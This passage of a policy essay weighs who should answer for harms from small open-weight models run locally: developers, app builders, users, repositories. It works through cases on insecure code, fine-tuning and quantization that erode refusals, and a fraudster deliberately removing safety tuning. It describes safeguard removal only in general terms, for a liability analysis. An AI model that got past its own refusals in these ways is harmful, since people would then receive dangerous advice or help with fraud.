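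*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the underlying problem, because fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards of closed models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison is less convincing for local models. A company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close the customer's account, but nobody else can do either when someone fine-tunes a model on their own laptop.

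Despite these objections, the developer still has a narrower duty to test how well refusals hold up after 4-bit quantization and ordinary fine-tuning, publish the results and warn builders about what it finds. Every builder benefits from tests the developer runs once. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes letting developers escape liability only if they have disclosed enough about what went into the model. A developer would then remain liable for hiding a known weakness, but could expect builders to take account of the weakness if it had explained it clearly.

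### The case for the product builder

The same paper says that a company that adapts an open model for a particular purpose should be the first to answer for the harm. The company chose the purpose, so it knows whether the users are programmers or patients. It also has the final file and the instructions, filters and permissions that ship with it, so it can test the combination people will use.

Medical evidence supports testing the whole product. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a test of 34 locally run models on a radiology safety benchmark. Safety and accuracy diverged, mainly across different ways of setting up the models. A hospital that chose a model for its accuracy score would not know how safe its own set-up was.

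But the builder may lack the skill to do this well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that developers know their models' limits but not how people will use them, while the companies that adapt the models for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable. A three-person start-up may not know that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) advises builders to find out what safety work the developer has done, then do the rest themselves or bargain for it, but a start-up that downloads a free model has nobody to bargain with.

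Being small is a weak excuse for skipping a precaution that takes few resources. A café with three staff still has to keep its fridge cold, and Kaya's comparison of dozens of model versions needed only one ordinary computer. The start-up's ignorance is a better argument for making developers publish warnings than for excusing builders who ignore them. This position is limited, however, because there may be no product builder to hold responsible when someone downloads a model and runs it in a general chat program.

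### The case for the user

When someone uses a local model to write a fake bank email, only that person intended the fraud. Millions of other people use the same model for homework or letters. Making the developer pay for the fraud would punish it for a stranger's choice and might deprive everyone else of a useful tool.

One difficulty is that the bank's customers may never find the fraudster, or may find someone with no money. That is a reason to investigate fraud better, but it doesn't show that the developer did anything wrong. The bar example is a more serious challenge because it suggests that someone who makes another person's wrongdoing much easier can share the blame. Whether a small model makes fraud much easier is a factual question, and it is the subject of the marginal-risk argument below.

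Many harmful uses are not deliberate. Sokhansanj notes that users may cause harm because they do not understand how a model works or which safeguards it has. A teenager who picks a model because it fits on an old laptop has not deliberately chosen one that won't refuse harmful requests. The case for holding users responsible is strong only when they knew what they were doing.

### Whether repositories should do more

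Repositories such as Hugging Face have the unusual advantage of being able to see and remove files without looking at anyone's laptop. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) shows how unprepared they once were. In 2022 a researcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a forum notorious for hatred, and Hugging Face had no content policy that covered it. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if the researcher added warnings and turned off the one-click demonstration. The company later blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which other people might use for research into detecting hate speech.

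Gorwa and Veale think models are harder to moderate than posts because a model, unlike a post, can produce any amount of new text, good or bad, depending on who runs it. They also found that model repositories fell into a gap between the rules for online platforms and those for AI.

Both sides can cite data on altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the refusals, and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Deleting an original therefore leaves most of the supply in place, but action against three accounts would cover 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, although 10a Labs says that copies of its files persist elsewhere. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

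Removing every uncensored model would also affect people who do no harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on or recommending uncensored models and classed a quarter of them as malicious by design. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses. A blanket ban would give one company a great deal of power over research and lawful speech.

Duties to provide information are easier to justify. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, which found that only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. A repository could require each uploader to name the original model, describe what they changed, and either give safety test results or mark the file "untested". This would take a volunteer a minute or two. The information would help the teenager with the old laptop and the start-up looking for a model to build on, though it would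 not stop a fraudster.

### Sokhansanj's proposals for local AI

Sokhansanj believes that top-down rules generally fail when models run on private machines, and suggests measures that developers and users could adopt voluntarily.

| Proposal | How it would work | Weakness that Sokhansanj acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labelling | Open-source communities agree on how to label AI-generated content and enforce this through reputation | It needs wide adoption and constant coordination |
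| "Ethical runtime environments" | An optional layer of software around the model enforces limits that the user has chosen | It may slow the model down, and people avoid tools that are hard to use |
| Community oversight | Developers and automated tools watch public projects for signs of harmful models | Contributors may see it as surveillance |
| Polycentric governance | Regulators, professions, repositories and others each make rules for their own area and copy what works | Coordination is expensive, and bad actors can look for the weakest rules |
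| Liability safe harbours | The law protects people who take precautions suited to their role | Critics of similar laws say they give powerful companies blanket immunity |

The second proposal suits people who want protection from their own model's mistakes. A therapist could block content that might hurt vulnerable patients, and a parent could set limits for a child. The voluntary measures would do little about the fake bank email, because the fraudster would not use them.

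Safe harbours would limit the liability of developers and app makers who take certain precautions. A developer might qualify by documenting the model and defending it against jailbreaks, and an app's maker by following the developer's safety guidance. There is a precedent in Ohio, where organisations with reasonable security controls can avoid liability for data breaches. Sokhansanj argues that people who fear being sued will hide their work, which makes it more dangerous.

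That may be true of volunteers, but a safe harbour leaves the injured person to pay for an accident. If every company in the chain takes the required precautions and a health app still recommends an overdose, the patient has hospital bills. In the EU, a safe harbour would probably conflict with the strict liability that now applies to software. American states have more freedom to try one, and could protect volunteers and researchers while leaving companies that sell products liable.

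### What a small model adds to existing risks

The marginal-risk argument says that people should judge a model by how much danger it adds to what already exists, such as search engines, hosted services and stronger open models. Kapoor and colleagues turned this into six steps, which apply to the fake bank email as follows:

1. Identify the threat. A lone fraudster wants emails that sound like a bank.
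2. Describe the risk without open models. Fraudsters already copy real bank letters, write their own or ask a hosted model for something that sounds innocent.
3. Describe the existing defences. Mail filters and banks' payment checks work whoever wrote the email.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. A local model offers fluent text with no fee per email and no account to lose, but nobody has measured how much more fraud results.
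5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. They can use small models too, as Chrome does to detect scams.
6. State the uncertainties. The biggest is that no company sees what people ask local models to write.

On this evidence, a model with three billion parameters probably adds little to the problem of scam emails, since a fraudster can use something better. Size matters even more for technical crimes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that the dangerous capability people gain by removing a model's safeguards grows with its size. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend only light measures, such as simplified tests, for models well below the frontier. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if the model made catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, a test that ordinary fraud would not meet.

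Some kinds of small models can still cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make intimate pictures of others without consent, and many of those models can run on a phone or laptop.

Small additions can also build up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases made fraud 2% more common than before, every one of them would look minor, yet together they would increase it by about 22%:

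1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

The report proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then comparing each release with that fixed limit as well as with the previous release.

### Why the argument is weaker for bad advice

Kapoor and colleagues designed their steps for intentional misuse. A fraudster looks for the best tool available, so a weak model adds little if a strong one exists. But a patient who trusts a model's advice usually asks whatever model is already on the phone, and a better one elsewhere does not help if the patient never consults it. The weaker the model on the phone, the more often its advice is likely to be wrong.

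The right comparison is with what that patient would otherwise have done. Suppose that people ask a health app 10,000 questions about doses and that it gives a dangerous answer to 2% of them. If they would otherwise have read the leaflet in the box and made a dangerous mistake 0.5% of the time, the app adds 150 dangerous mistakes:

(10,000 × 0.02) − (10,000 × 0.005) = 200 − 50 = 150

If they had no leaflet and would have guessed wrongly 5% of the time, the app would instead prevent 300. These rates are invented, but they show that the same model can be harmful in one product and helpful in another. The app's maker can find out which is true much more easily than the model's developer can, so the marginal-risk argument supports holding the product builder responsible for bad advice. It gives no reason to excuse a company just because its model is small.

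### First case: a bundled model suggests insecure code

A programmer writing a booking program at a small company accepts a line of code from the model built into a code editor. The line lets anything a customer types become part of a database command. The company sells the program, and an attacker uses the flaw to copy customers' details.

The company should have reviewed the code, which takes little extra work because programmers make the same mistake without AI. But this type of flaw is well known, so the editor's maker could have tested its model for it once and blocked the pattern for every user. For common mistakes, that precaution takes the least work overall. Flaws that depend on how the rest of the program works are easier for the company to catch in its own review, because the editor may have access to only part of the code.

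The law, including the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, mainly applies to the company that sold the booking program. Any claim by that company against the editor's maker would depend largely on their contract, which may limit what it can recover. The EU's product liability rules do not cover its business losses. The editor's maker therefore has a commercial reason to prevent common flaws but little legal pressure to do so. Customers could add pressure by asking for security test results before they buy.

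### Second case: harmless fine-tuning weakens a health app's refusals

A start-up fine-tunes a small model on thousands of ordinary questions about medicines. Its app gets better at explaining leaflets, but also starts answering dangerous requests that the original model would have refused. A user in distress follows one of the app's answers and is seriously injured.

The start-up could easily have prevented this by comparing the model's refusals before and after training and restoring any that were lost. The developer could even more easily have issued a short warning, which would have reached every builder, but a warning works only if the start-up reads it and runs the test.

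EU law holds the right party responsible here, because the start-up is strictly liable as the app's manufacturer. An American claimant who had to prove negligence could cite the missing test. EU law does less to prevent the accident, because the AI Act requires such a test only if the app counts as high-risk. A start-up with no money or insurance may also be unable to pay compensation. The injured user might then seek it from the model's developer, which was much less able to prevent the harm. Compulsory insurance for health apps would address that problem better than making the developer pay for the start-up's failure to test.

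### Third case: a volunteer's quantized file behaves worse than the original

A volunteer compresses a small model to 3 bits per weight and uploads it. The compressed model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original. A student with an old laptop downloads it and acts on dangerous advice that the original would have refused to give.

The volunteer who made the file could have tested it. But one student developer's account in the 10a Labs data holds more than 26,000 converted models, and testing them all at an hour each would take about three years of computer time. The model's developer could prevent more harm for less money by publishing its own tested files in the common sizes, since each test would protect everyone who downloaded that file. The repository could test the most popular volunteer files and mark the rest "untested".

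The law holds almost none of them responsible. The EU's product liability rules don't cover the volunteer if the work is non-commercial, and the AI Act normally places no duties on the converter or the repository for the file. The developer can argue that the defect appeared only after someone else changed the model. No company built the file into an app, so the student has no product builder to sue either.

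This is the widest gap of the four, and making volunteers liable would be a poor way to close it. Many would stop, and people with old laptops would have fewer files to choose from or would compress the models themselves. Requiring large repositories to label files would do much less harm. It would not compensate the student, but it might have led the student to choose a different file.

### Fourth case: a user removes the safety tuning on purpose

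A fraudster fine-tunes a small model until it stops refusing, then uses it to write hundreds of fake bank emails.

The fraudster could have prevented the harm simply by not committing the crime. Among the other parties, banks and email companies probably have the cheapest precautions, because payment checks and mail filters also stop scams that no AI wrote. The developer has no comparable option, because current tamper-resistant training does not last and a model that can write a genuine bank letter can also write a fake one.

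Fraud law already holds the fraudster responsible, so the difficulty is finding them. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who should answer when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. For a small model and an ordinary scam, there is little reason to hold the developer responsible too, since the fraudster had other ways to write the scam emails. The case for doing so would be much stronger if the model gave criminals help they could not easily get elsewhere and the developer knew this before release.

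If the fraudster also publishes the altered model, the repository hosting it can easily act by removing the file before many people have copied it. The repository has better grounds for removal if the fraudster advertises the model there for fraud than if they say only that it does not refuse requests.
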